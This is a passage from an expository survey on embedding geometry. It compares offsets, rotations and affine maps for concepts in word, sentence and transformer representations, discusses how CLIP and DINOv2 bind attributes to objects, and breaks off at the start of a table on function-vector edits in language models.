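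| People prefer answers near the parallelogram point | GloVe's geometry captures part of what makes an analogy good | The geometry of other networks |

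## Comparing translations, rotations and affine maps on unseen pairs

A single counterfactual pair isn't enough to tell whether a concept acts as an offset or as a rotation. If turning the concept on moves an embedding from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the change could be the offset (−1, 1) or a quarter turn about the origin. A second pair that starts at (2, 0) can distinguish them, because the offset would move it to (1, 1) and the quarter turn would move it to (0, 2). If the second embedding moves to (5, 3) instead, neither the offset nor the quarter turn fits, but some affine map still fits both pairs.

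### How many pairs each map can fit

The flexibility of a map depends on its number of free parameters, which are the numbers that a researcher can adjust to fit the data:

| Map | Free parameters in d dimensions | With d = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | d | 300 |
| Rotation | d(d − 1)/2 | 44,850 |
| Affine map | d² + d | 90,300 |

In d dimensions, each pair supplies d equations, so one pair determines a translation and every further pair tests it. An affine map can fit almost any d + 1 pairs exactly. In 300 dimensions that is 301 pairs, and each relation in BATS has only 50.

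A rotation can fit a set of pairs exactly only if the starting vectors have the same lengths, and the same angles between them, as the end vectors. This restriction matters less in high dimensions, where unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose we draw 50 vectors of length 1 at random in 300 dimensions and pair them with 50 others drawn the same way. These pairs contain no pattern, but after the best rotation, the average cosine similarity between a vector and its partner is still about 0.95. The best offset gives about 0.02. On a new random pair, both would score about 0. Rotations, like affine maps, therefore have to be tested on unseen pairs.

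A fair comparison also needs a do-nothing baseline, which is the score for leaving the embedding unchanged. For word analogies, this is Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline. For sentences, the baseline can be very high, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.80, they are about 37° apart. If a method's prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the negated sentence, it is still about 33° away, only about 4° closer than the unchanged embedding.

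### Why scaling to length one hides the difference

Scaling embeddings to length 1 makes a translation look partly like a rotation. Adding (0, 0.5) to (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), which after scaling is the original point turned by about 27°. Adding the same vector to (0, 1) gives (0, 1.5), which scales back to (0, 1). A rotation would turn both points by the same angle.

For small changes to nearby points, translations and rotations are almost the same. For example, if one point is at (1, 0) and another is on the unit circle 10° anticlockwise from it, adding (0, 0.1) turns the first by 5.7° and the second by 5.5°. A rotation of 5.6° would match both turns to within about 0.1°, far less than the usual variation between word pairs or sentences.

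A better test uses starting points that lie far apart and checks whether the map changes the angles between them. Adding (0, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and then scaling the results reduces the angle between them from 90° to 78°, which no rotation can do because rotations preserve angles.

### Rotations that imitate offsets

*Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compares offsets with two kinds of matrix on the 14 relations of the Google set. One is an orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation that may include a reflection, and the other is an unrestricted matrix A. The main results use GloVe vectors.

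Since each relation has fewer word pairs than the vectors have dimensions, Ethayarajh did not fit the matrices to the pairs. The procedure first averages the offsets of all the pairs in a relation to get one vector b. It then draws 2,000 words at random from the vocabulary, adds b to each of their vectors, and finds the matrices that best reproduce this shift. The final step applies each map to the first word of every pair and checks whether the nearest word is the second. These are some of the accuracies:

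| Relation | Orthogonal matrix | Unrestricted matrix | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Family (gender) | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Cities and states | 52.9% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| Currencies | 30.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Opposites | 62.1% | 58.6% | 51.7% |
| Plural verbs | 90.0% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 14 | 76.1% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

Ethayarajh concluded that orthogonal and linear maps can represent word relationships as well as offsets can. Ethayarajh didn't recommend them for solving analogies, because finding an orthogonal matrix takes much more computation, but was interested in what later networks could learn from word vectors. A single attention head, a unit that a transformer uses to combine information from different words, has enough capacity to apply such a matrix.

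The small differences in accuracy mean little. The percentages for currencies correspond to 9, 14 and 8 correct answers out of 30. The offset had the highest average cosine similarity between the predicted point and the right word in 13 of the 14 relations.

More importantly, the experiment can't show that a relation is a rotation, because the matrices learned about the relation only from b. A short calculation shows what they learned. Let m be the average of the sampled word vectors, and let S be the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the same vectors. The least-squares solution is then

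Ax = x + (m · S⁻¹x) b

The unrestricted matrix moves every word along b, by a distance that depends on the word. For example, if m is (1, 0), S is the identity and b is (0, 0.5), the word at (1, 1) moves by (0, 0.5), the word at (2, 1) moves by (0, 1) and the word at (0, 1) doesn't move. The matrix's slightly higher accuracy is at most weak evidence for a shared direction of varying length.

If the sampled vectors averaged zero, the formula would reduce to Ax = x, and the best orthogonal matrix would also leave every word vector unchanged. How much either matrix differs from the identity matrix therefore depends on how far the average word vector is from the origin. Ethayarajh gives no score for the identity matrix, and the test uses the same pairs that determined b.

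Ethayarajh mentions that orthogonal maps preserve inner products, and this property could be used for a stronger test. If one orthogonal map takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", the inner product of "king" and "man" must equal that of "queen" and "woman", which an offset doesn't require.

### Factual relations as affine maps

Affine maps have had more success inside language models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. In a typical example, the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the model's internal state at the last word of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer state from which it predicts the next word. The researchers asked whether one matrix and one vector per relation could replace the many nonlinear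 steps between s and o.

They did not fit these to pairs either. For each of eight example subjects sᵢ, they calculated the Jacobian Jᵢ, a matrix that gives the effect on each coordinate of o of a tiny change in each coordinate of s. If F is the model's own computation from s to o, they set

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

and approximated the model by

o ≈ βWs + b

W alone makes o change too little when the subject changes, and the factor β corrects for this. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, β was 2.25.

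Hernandez and colleagues tested this on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, using only facts the model got right. Their main measure, faithfulness, is how often, for new subjects, the map produces the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the full model. In 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. But faithfulness was below 6% for companies and their chief executives, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. For such relations, the model seems to use a computation that no single affine map captures.

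The matrix was essential. With β set to 0, every subject gets the same output, b, which matched the model's output 17% of the time on average, compared with 59% for β = 2.25. A matrix fitted by regression to eight examples also did worse than W, as expected for a map with so many free parameters. The Jacobian avoids this problem because it contains information from the model's own computation as well as from the eight input–output pairs.

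Hernandez and colleagues also tested a translation, s + b, where b is the average of o − s, and a baseline that reads the answer directly from s. Both had low faithfulness. These experiments come close to the comparison we need, but they did not include a rotation.

However, the failure of the translation doesn't refute the constant-offset claim, because s and o come from different layers. Suppose that, in the middle layer, capitals differ from their countries by a constant offset v, and that the later layers act roughly as the affine map Mx + c. The final state for the capital is then

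M(s + v) + c = Ms + (Mv + c)

This is an affine function of s, and it is a translation only if M is the identity. An affine map between layers is therefore compatible with a constant offset within each layer.

A second experiment used the map in reverse. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final state o′ of a guitarist, solved WΔs = o′ − o for Δs, and added Δs to the state for "Miles Davis". They used an approximate inverse of W because a full inverse greatly amplifies noise. The edits produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average. Because the final states came from particular subjects, Δs could differ between edits. If the final states for "trumpet" and "guitar" were the same for every musician, Δs would be a constant offset for the change from trumpet to guitar.

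### What the matrix and the constant contribute

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide variation in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries and their capitals but 7.5% for people and their fathers. They then exchanged the parts of maps for relations with the same subjects. For example, they combined the constant b for "capital city" with the matrix for "largest city". The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave:

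| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix and constant | Own constant, other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Professional sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant largely determined which relation the map computed, while the matrix supplied information about the subject. Where two relations can share a matrix, switching from one to the other adds the same vector to the output for every subject, so the affine maps contain a constant offset for a change of relation rather than of subject. The evidence covers only two pairs of relations and a few dozen subjects. The maps for the two city relations were right for only 12 of the 22 countries, whereas the model was right for all 22.

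In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties rather than distinct relations. For example, the map from capital cities to countries and the map from foods to countries both extract "country of X". A map generalised to a new relation only if the two relations were close in meaning.

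Rohweder and colleagues also used a neutral prompt that didn't mention the relation, "… is known for", to predict how well a relation's map would work. They averaged Jacobians from this prompt, used them to predict what the model would output about an entity, and checked how highly this prediction ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They concluded that an affine map works well when the subject's representation already makes the answer prominent. For example, countries are more strongly associated with their capitals than most people are with their fathers.

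Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they scored the map, so its faithfulness on new subjects may be lower. They also scored only the first token of each answer, as Hernandez and colleagues did. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could agree with it in those cases without distinguishing one university from another.

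### Dependence on frequency

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training text explains why some relations have good affine maps. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject, such as "France", appeared near its object, such as "Paris", in the training text. They then measured how often edits like the one from trumpet to guitar succeeded.

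The success rate correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight stages of training and found the same threshold early and late. After 41 billion tokens of text, a relation with enough co-occurrences was already likely to have a good map.

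The correlation doesn't establish that frequency produces the affine structure. Models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with edit success in OLMo-7B. But accuracy and edit success sometimes differed. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, while edits for that relation succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model can therefore answer correctly about facts that no single affine map captures. At an earlier stage of training, 65% of edits for the relation between foods and their countries succeeded, but only 42% of answers were correct.

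These findings resemble the ones for word2vec, whose analogies also worked better for words that often occur together.

### Turning each sentence separately

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, proposed a rotation method for whole sentences called Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE). It is meant to predict the embedding of, say, a negated sentence from that of the original. The method treats sentence embeddings as points on a sphere and has three steps:

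1. For each training pair, find the tangent vector that points along the sphere from the original sentence n to the changed sentence. Then apply a rotation R(n) that takes n to a fixed reference point, so that all the tangent vectors start from the same place.
2. Average these vectors to get one vector p.
3. For a new sentence, use the reverse of its own rotation to carry p back to that sentence, and move along the sphere in the resulting direction by a distance equal to the length of p.

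RISE therefore works like telling travellers in different cities to go 1,000 km north-east. They all cover the same distance on the same compass heading, but their paths point in different directions in space. A single rotation of the embedding space would instead be like turning the globe on its axis, which moves cities on the equator the furthest and leaves the poles where they are.

RISE's directions also depend on which rotation we choose to take each sentence to the reference point, since many would work. The choice is arbitrary, like where we put the north pole when defining compass headings. Freenor and Alvarez give two constructions, one of them a reflection, which can send the same tangent vector in opposite directions.

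RISE has about as many free parameters as an offset, because all it learns is p. Freenor and Alvarez compared it with mean difference vectors, which also average displacements measured along the sphere, and with the single rotation that best fits all the training pairs. They used two collections of English sentence pairs. BLiMP contains pairs that differ minimally in grammar, and SICK contains pairs with related or contradictory meanings. They also had GPT-4.5 write sentences in seven languages and then negate them, make them conditional or make them more polite. The scores are average cosine similarities between predicted and actual embeddings on unseen pairs:

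| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Mean difference vectors | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| One global rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.62 |

RISE and the mean difference vectors perform almost equally well. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer RISE's separate rotations to an average difference, at least when both move along the sphere.

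The global rotation may have failed because it was too flexible. In 1,024 dimensions it has 523,776 free parameters, compared with 1,023 for p, and pairs from one language don't determine what it does in directions in which only other languages vary. This could explain the high scores within a language and low scores between languages. Freenor and Alvarez instead attribute the failure to the rotation's rigidity and to the use of flat rather than curved geometry, but a rotation about the origin keeps every point on the sphere.

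The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Freenor and Alvarez report how far RISE exceeds random baselines, but random vectors in a space of this size have cosine similarities near 0, so almost any method beats them. Without a baseline that leaves the original sentence's vector unchanged, we also can't tell how much of the 0.97 on BLiMP comes from the method and how much from the paired sentences being nearly identical.

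Their figures for SICK also disagree. The comparison of methods gives RISE a score of 0.84, but its scores for the three embedding models are 0.62, 0.63 and 0.74, which average 0.66. The global rotation scores 0.67, which is well below 0.84 but about the same as 0.66.

As further support, Freenor and Alvarez offer a proof that two small RISE changes give nearly the same result in either order, as additions do. The difference is at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Small rotations also have this property. For example, swapping the order of two 10° turns about different axes changes the result by less than 2°. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish offsets from rotations, and it describes the method rather than the embeddings.

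### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

Translations and rotations also differ in what they assume about the embedding space. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. A constant offset stays constant when we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A, as it did for the output vectors of a language model. It also stays constant when we add a fixed vector t to every embedding, because t cancels in the differences. An affine map remains an affine map under both changes.

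If we replace every embedding v with Av + t, a rotation R generally doesn't remain a rotation, because its matrix becomes ARA⁻¹. For example, a quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x). If A doubles the first coordinate, the quarter turn becomes a map that takes (x, y) to (−2y, x/2). This map moves (2, 0) to (0, 1), halving its length, which no rotation does. Adding a nonzero t also moves the centre of the turn away from the origin.

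The new map is still a rotation if we measure lengths and angles with a different inner product, one that divides the product of the first coordinates by 4. So to claim that a concept acts as a rotation, we also have to specify the inner product. The arguments from symmetric relations and cycles don't depend on that choice, since applying the new map four times still returns every point to its start.

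In a transformer's attention layers, one matrix turns each internal state into a "query" and another turns it into a "key", and the network compares queries with keys by their inner products. Yao and colleagues show that, for the basic form of attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every output unchanged but can change the angles between queries. A claim that a concept rotates the queries could then be true of one set of weights and false of another that computes the same function. This change doesn't affect the main internal state that passes from layer to layer, so it doesn't rule out claims about rotations there.

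Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that network, but say that researchers must show that the same geometry appears in other training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. For sentence embeddings, there is also a practical reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, since people usually compare them by cosine similarity.

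The choice of inner product also affects comparisons on unseen pairs. An offset estimated by averaging, or an affine map fitted by least squares to enough pairs, still predicts the same points after a change of coordinates, but the best-fitting rotation can change and predict different ones. A rotation could therefore predict unseen pairs better than an offset in one coordinate system and worse in another, with the same network and the same pairs.

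## Whether a sum can record which attribute belongs to which object

Sums of concept vectors describe single objects fairly well, but a scene with two objects creates a new difficulty. Suppose that the embedding of a scene is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts in it. Then

f(red cube, blue sphere) = u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere) = f(blue cube, red sphere)

because the order of addition doesn't matter. The embedding records which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call the task of keeping track of this the binding problem, and they call a representation that fails at it a bag of concepts, or a bag of words.

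If changing an object from red to blue adds the same vector whichever object changes, the embedding cannot record which object is blue. In a scene with a red cube and a red sphere, turning the cube blue would give the same embedding as turning the sphere blue. To tell the two resulting scenes apart, a network needs different offsets for the cube's colour and the sphere's colour, although each offset can still be constant across backgrounds and other contexts.

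### Tests of CLIP

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose which of five phrases, such as "red cube", described each image. With one object in the image, it was right 92.4% of the time. With two objects, two of the wrong phrases swapped the objects' colours and shapes, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere. Accuracy fell to 31.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

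A model that recognised every colour and shape but couldn't tell which colour belonged to which shape would have to guess among the right phrase and the two swapped ones, so it would score about 33%. CLIP's errors fit this description, since only 1.5% of them had both words wrong. On two other sets of colour–shape combinations, CLIP scored 27.0% and 7.2%.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, argue that testing CLIP with phrases about a single object is unfair. For an image of a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" is false but mentions a feature of each object, while "yellow sphere" describes only one of them. CLIP is trained to match whole captions to whole images, so it may score "yellow cube" higher. They therefore tested whether CLIP scored a full, correct caption above the same caption with the colours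 swapped. Its accuracy was still little better than chance.

They then examined the image and text embeddings separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to read its colour or other attribute from the embedding of a two-object scene. The table compares the results:

| Scenes | CLIP's choice of caption | Probe on images | Probe on text | Choice of caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
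| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 56% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy for the captions and 12% to 25% for the probes. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on whether it stands on the left or right, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

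Both encoders therefore record the binding, but differently. Suppose that the text encoder stores it in the third coordinate and the image encoder stores it in the fourth. The inner product never multiplies these two coordinates together, so the correct and swapped captions get the same score. A matrix that moves the third coordinate to the fourth would solve the problem.

Koishigarina and colleagues looked for such a matrix A by replacing CLIP's usual score with

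f(image) · A f(text)

and training A on correct and swapped captions, without changing CLIP itself. The last column of the table shows the result. If the two captions had exactly the same text embedding, no matrix could separate them, so the success of A confirms that the information was already there. The test scenes were new pairs of objects, however, and not new combinations of colour and shape.

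The probe results need careful interpretation, because even encoders trained to ignore binding retain some information about it. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to identify which colours were present in the coloured-shape scenes. Probes on these encoders reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text. A strict bag of concepts would allow only about 56%, because the probe would have to guess between two colours except in the one scene in eight where both objects share a colour. For images, CLIP's 96% is still well above the control.

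The accuracy of CLIP's image probes also fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many. The text probes stayed above 80%.

Other architectures can do better. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) repeated the five-phrase test with an additional shape. CLIP scored 34.3% on the main set of test combinations, and training it further on other combinations reduced its score to 23.4%. The same kind of training raised the score of ViLT, which processes the words and the image together in one network, from 29.1% to 83.5%. Part of the reason may be that CLIP has to compress the image into one vector before comparing it with any text, although the two models also differ in other ways.

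### Scenes as sums of objects

A sum can record binding if it has one vector for each object instead of one for each concept. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested whether

f(scene) ≈ u(object 1) + u(object 2)

holds for scenes with two objects. They estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain a red cube, much as ideal words are averages over captions that contain a word. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between scene embeddings that the sums explain:

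| Encoder | R², one vector per object | R², one vector per object and position |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Untrained text | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| CLIP images (PUG:SPARE) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Untrained images (PUG:SPARE) | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The left-hand values use the same vector for an object wherever it appears, while the right-hand values use separate vectors for the object in first and second place. Part of the improvement therefore comes from letting position affect the embedding. Training raised the fit in every case.

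Uselis and colleagues also used the object vectors to edit scenes. To turn a red cube into a green one, they computed

f(scene) − u(red cube) + u(green cube)

and checked whether the nearest real scene embedding was the intended one. With vectors averaged over all scenes, this worked 99% of the time for CLIP's captions, 100% for images of coloured shapes and 86% for images of animals. For coloured shapes, it worked 97% of the time even when the object vectors came from images of a single object.

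These results are for scenes whose two objects share no colour or shape. When the objects shared one, as a red cube and a red sphere do, success fell from 100% to 38% for the images of coloured shapes and from 99% to 73% for captions. If the embedding were an exact sum of the objects' contributions, the edit would work equally well whether or not they shared a feature, so the objects must affect each other's contributions. Uselis and colleagues suggest that shared features interfere with each other.

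The successful edits also don't prove that the object vectors themselves carry the binding. Suppose we replace only the concept vector for "red" with the one for "green" in a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere. Whatever marks the sphere as blue remains, and this may be enough to make the result closer to "green cube, blue sphere" than to "blue cube, green sphere".

Whether object vectors carry binding depends on their geometry. If scenes are exact sums of objects, the difference between the two scenes with swapped colours is

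u(red cube) − u(blue cube) − u(red sphere) + u(blue sphere)

Suppose one scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Adding the object vectors in each scene gives the same sum exactly when the four vectors form a parallelogram. If changing the colour adds the same offset to every object, the sums are therefore equal and don't record which object has which colour. A network that represents scenes as sums of objects can record this only if the vectors depart from a parallelogram.

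### Why a high R² does not settle the matter

CLIP's object vectors nearly form parallelograms. When Uselis and colleagues modelled scenes as sums of separate vectors for each colour, shape or other concept, R² was 0.83 for text, only slightly below the 0.90 they got with vectors for whole objects. For images, R² was 0.30 with concept vectors and 0.75 with object vectors, rising to 0.71 and 0.84 when each position had its own vectors. R² measures how much of the variation a sum explains, not how important that variation is, so the high values don't establish that CLIP is mostly a bag of concepts.

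A small example shows the difference. Let the object vectors be

red cube = (1, 1, 0.2), blue sphere = (−1, −1, 0.2)

blue cube = (−1, 1, −0.2), red sphere = (1, −1, −0.2)

The first coordinate gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The third is an interaction term, equal to 0.2 times the product of the other two. Adding the objects in each scene gives

red cube + blue sphere = (0, 0, 0.4)

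blue cube + red sphere = (0, 0, −0.4)

Without the third coordinate, both scenes would be at the origin. With it, a linear probe can easily tell them apart.

Across all 16 ways to choose a first and a second object, each of the first two coordinates has a variance of 2, and the third has a variance of 0.08. A sum of concept vectors reproduces the first two coordinates perfectly and misses the third, so its R² is 4/4.08, or 98%. The remaining 2% contains all the information about binding. If we replaced the third coordinate with random variation of the same size, R² would still be 98%, but we would lose the information about binding.

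Uselis and colleagues did a similar calculation on real embeddings. They subtracted the concept vectors from each scene and trained new probes on what was left:

| Probe | Before subtraction | After subtracting concepts | After subtracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, text | 100% | 6% | 5% |
| Objects, text | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| Concepts, images | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Objects, images | 96% | 85% | 1% |

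The small remainder was enough for the probes to identify the objects almost perfectly in text and fairly well in images. They could identify a red cube but not the colour red. This can happen because the interaction term varies between combinations but doesn't indicate colour by itself. In the example, a term of 0.2 can come from either a red cube or a blue sphere.

In an untrained image encoder, the subtraction likewise lowered accuracy on objects only from 71% to 66%. Some interaction therefore exists before training, as we would expect from a network with many nonlinear steps.

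### Interactions, tensor products and matrices

The interaction term is whatever an object vector contains beyond the sum of its concept vectors. If each combination has its own unrelated term, a network with eight colours and eight shapes has to learn 64 of them, and it can't derive the term for a red cube from what it has learned about red spheres and blue cubes. A rule that calculates the term from the parts would avoid this.

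Paul Smolensky proposed such a rule in 1990. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of all the products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Let red and cube both be (1, 0), and let blue and sphere both be (0, 1), with colours and shapes in separate spaces. With colours as rows and shapes as columns, the two scenes are

red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere = [1 0; 0 1]

blue ⊗ cube + red ⊗ sphere = [0 1; 1 0]

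where the semicolon separates the rows. To find the cube's colour, we multiply the table by the vector for "cube". The result is (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. This works for any number of objects if the shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and no two objects have the same shape. The disadvantage is size, because two vectors with 500 entries produce a table with 250,000. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry keeps only the diagonal of the table, and a method called circular convolution adds up its entries along wrapped diagonals. Both produce a vector of the original size.

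Matrices can also bind attributes to objects. If adjectives are matrices that multiply noun vectors, "red" might leave a noun's vector unchanged while "blue" doubles its first coordinate. With cube = (1, 0) and sphere = (0, 1), a red cube and a blue sphere add up to (1, 1), but a blue cube and a red sphere add up to (2, 1).

Lewis and colleagues compared several of these methods. They trained vectors or matrices for the words so that the resulting phrases matched CLIP's image embeddings, which they left unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the five-phrase test with two objects:

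| Method for combining adjective and noun | Combinations used in training | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32.5% | 21.4% |
| Sum of words bound to grammatical roles | 25.2% | 20.4% |
| Entry-by-entry product | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| Circular convolution | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Matrix times vector | 99.4% | 0.1% |

The poor results for sums were unavoidable. Suppose an image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, phrases are sums of word vectors, and scores are inner products with the image embedding. Ranking "red cube" above "red sphere" then requires "cube" to score higher than "sphere", because "red" adds the same amount to both phrases. Ranking "yellow sphere" above "yellow cube" requires the opposite, so no image embedding can produce both rankings.

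The method that uses grammatical roles comes from Smolensky's work, but it doesn't test whether tensor products can bind colours to shapes. It binds "red" to the adjective role and "cube" to the noun role, then adds the results, so the phrase is still represented as a sum of one term for the colour and one for the shape.

The matrices and products were highly accurate on the training combinations, so CLIP's image embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object there, in a form that can be recovered with an inner product. But what the matrices and products learned about familiar objects didn't carry over to new ones. On unseen combinations they scored far below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they were biased towards phrases from training.

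### Which rule the networks follow

Uselis and colleagues looked for a rule behind CLIP's object vectors. They trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes (or other concepts), then tested them on scenes made only of objects the networks had not seen. Probes recovered the right concepts from the predicted embeddings in at least 97% of cases, but the right objects in at most 21% of cases for CLIP's text, 17% for its images and 10% for DINOv2's images. A formula that used products of concept vectors had near-zero accuracy on objects. CLIP's interaction terms therefore seem largely specific to each combination, although these methods could have missed a more complicated rule.

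This may also explain why CLIP's two encoders record binding differently. Their encodings of new objects would match if both followed the same simple rule, but there is little reason to expect a match if each learns the combinations separately.

Other networks can learn a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, using a loss similar to CLIP's. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised unseen objects accurately after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. The formula that best predicted these models' scene embeddings was

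sum of all concept vectors + v₁(red) ∘ v₁(cube) ∘ v₂(blue) ∘ v₂(sphere)

where ∘ is the entry-by-entry product and the subscripts mark the first and second object. A sum alone predicted the concepts but not the objects. Across about 500 models, those that generalised better also fitted the formula better. Because the formula multiplies the features of both objects together, its scenes aren't sums of separate object vectors.

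Most of these models received lists of symbols instead of images, but Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiments using pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders. The results favour products as the way to bind new combinations, but they don't show that the models use full tensor products, which the formula doesn't contain.

Crowded images provide more evidence of products. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the single vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise an image. Their images contained 18 objects from a set of 64 combinations of colour and shape. A list of the colours and shapes present leaves some uncertainty about which objects are in the image, and they measured how much of that uncertainty the vector resolved. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of the missing information, quadratic probes, which use products of pairs of coordinates, recovered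 37.9%, and deep networks recovered 42.4%.

If the summary vector were an exact sum of 64 linearly independent object vectors, a linear probe could identify every object. The sums that work for two objects therefore don't seem to extend to 18. A more restricted quadratic probe, which gave a red square the score

(U_red x) · (V_square x) + constant

did almost as well as the unrestricted one. Here x is the summary vector together with the correct answers for the objects already checked, U_red is a matrix shared by all red objects, and V_square is a matrix shared by all squares. So there is some regularity in how colours and shapes combine, even though the product formula failed to predict DINOv2's embeddings in the two-object experiments. The two findings are compatible, because a simple rule for reading familiar objects from an embedding need not be a rule for constructing the embeddings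 of new ones. All 64 combinations could appear in the training images of Huang and colleagues, who tested the probes on new sets of objects.

A network can also use several vectors to represent a scene. DINOv2 produces a separate vector for each patch of the image, and a probe that could choose which patches to use recovered 94.1% of the binding information. When each object has its own patches, the network can add a cube's colour and shape together without confusing them with those of a sphere elsewhere in the image.

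## Offsets inside language models: where they appear and what adding them does

Even a perfectly constant offset may have no effect on a model's output. Suppose that a model's internal state has two coordinates, that changing a word from singular to plural always adds (0, 1), and that the later layers use only the first coordinate. A linear probe could detect from the state whether the word is plural, but the model's output would not depend on the second coordinate. To test whether an offset affects the output, researchers add the vector to the internal state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted.

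Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found a gap in two Llama 3.1 models between representing a concept and using it. They gave the models prompts with examples of a concept, such as antonyms, and summed the outputs of the three attention heads that best distinguished the concepts. This "concept vector" sometimes matched the right concept even when the model answered wrongly. Many of the heads that best tracked the concept also had little effect on the answer when the researchers copied their outputs into prompts with scrambled examples.

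### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the internal state. If x is the state and o is the output of a feed-forward part, the new state is

x + o, where o = F(x)

Addition is therefore built into the architecture, so it isn't evidence of a constant offset. Because o depends on x, the layer could add a different vector for every country. The constant-offset claim requires o to be about the same for Poland as for China.

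Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such a vector. They first applied the model's output matrix to the state after each layer, which shows the word the model would predict if it stopped there. When GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, was asked for the capital of Poland, the leading word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. They found the same order, first the word from the question and then the answer, in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and also when the task was to capitalise a word or put a verb into the past tense. These results cover only the questions that the models answered correctly.

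In the example, the feed-forward part of layer 19 made the switch to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues took the vector it had added and inserted it into unrelated prompts, such as repetitions of "table mug free China", which give no hint that the capital is wanted. They replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with this one vector, and "Beijing" became the leading word. The table gives the results for many words, with one vector for each task:

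| Task | Correct answer ranked first | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
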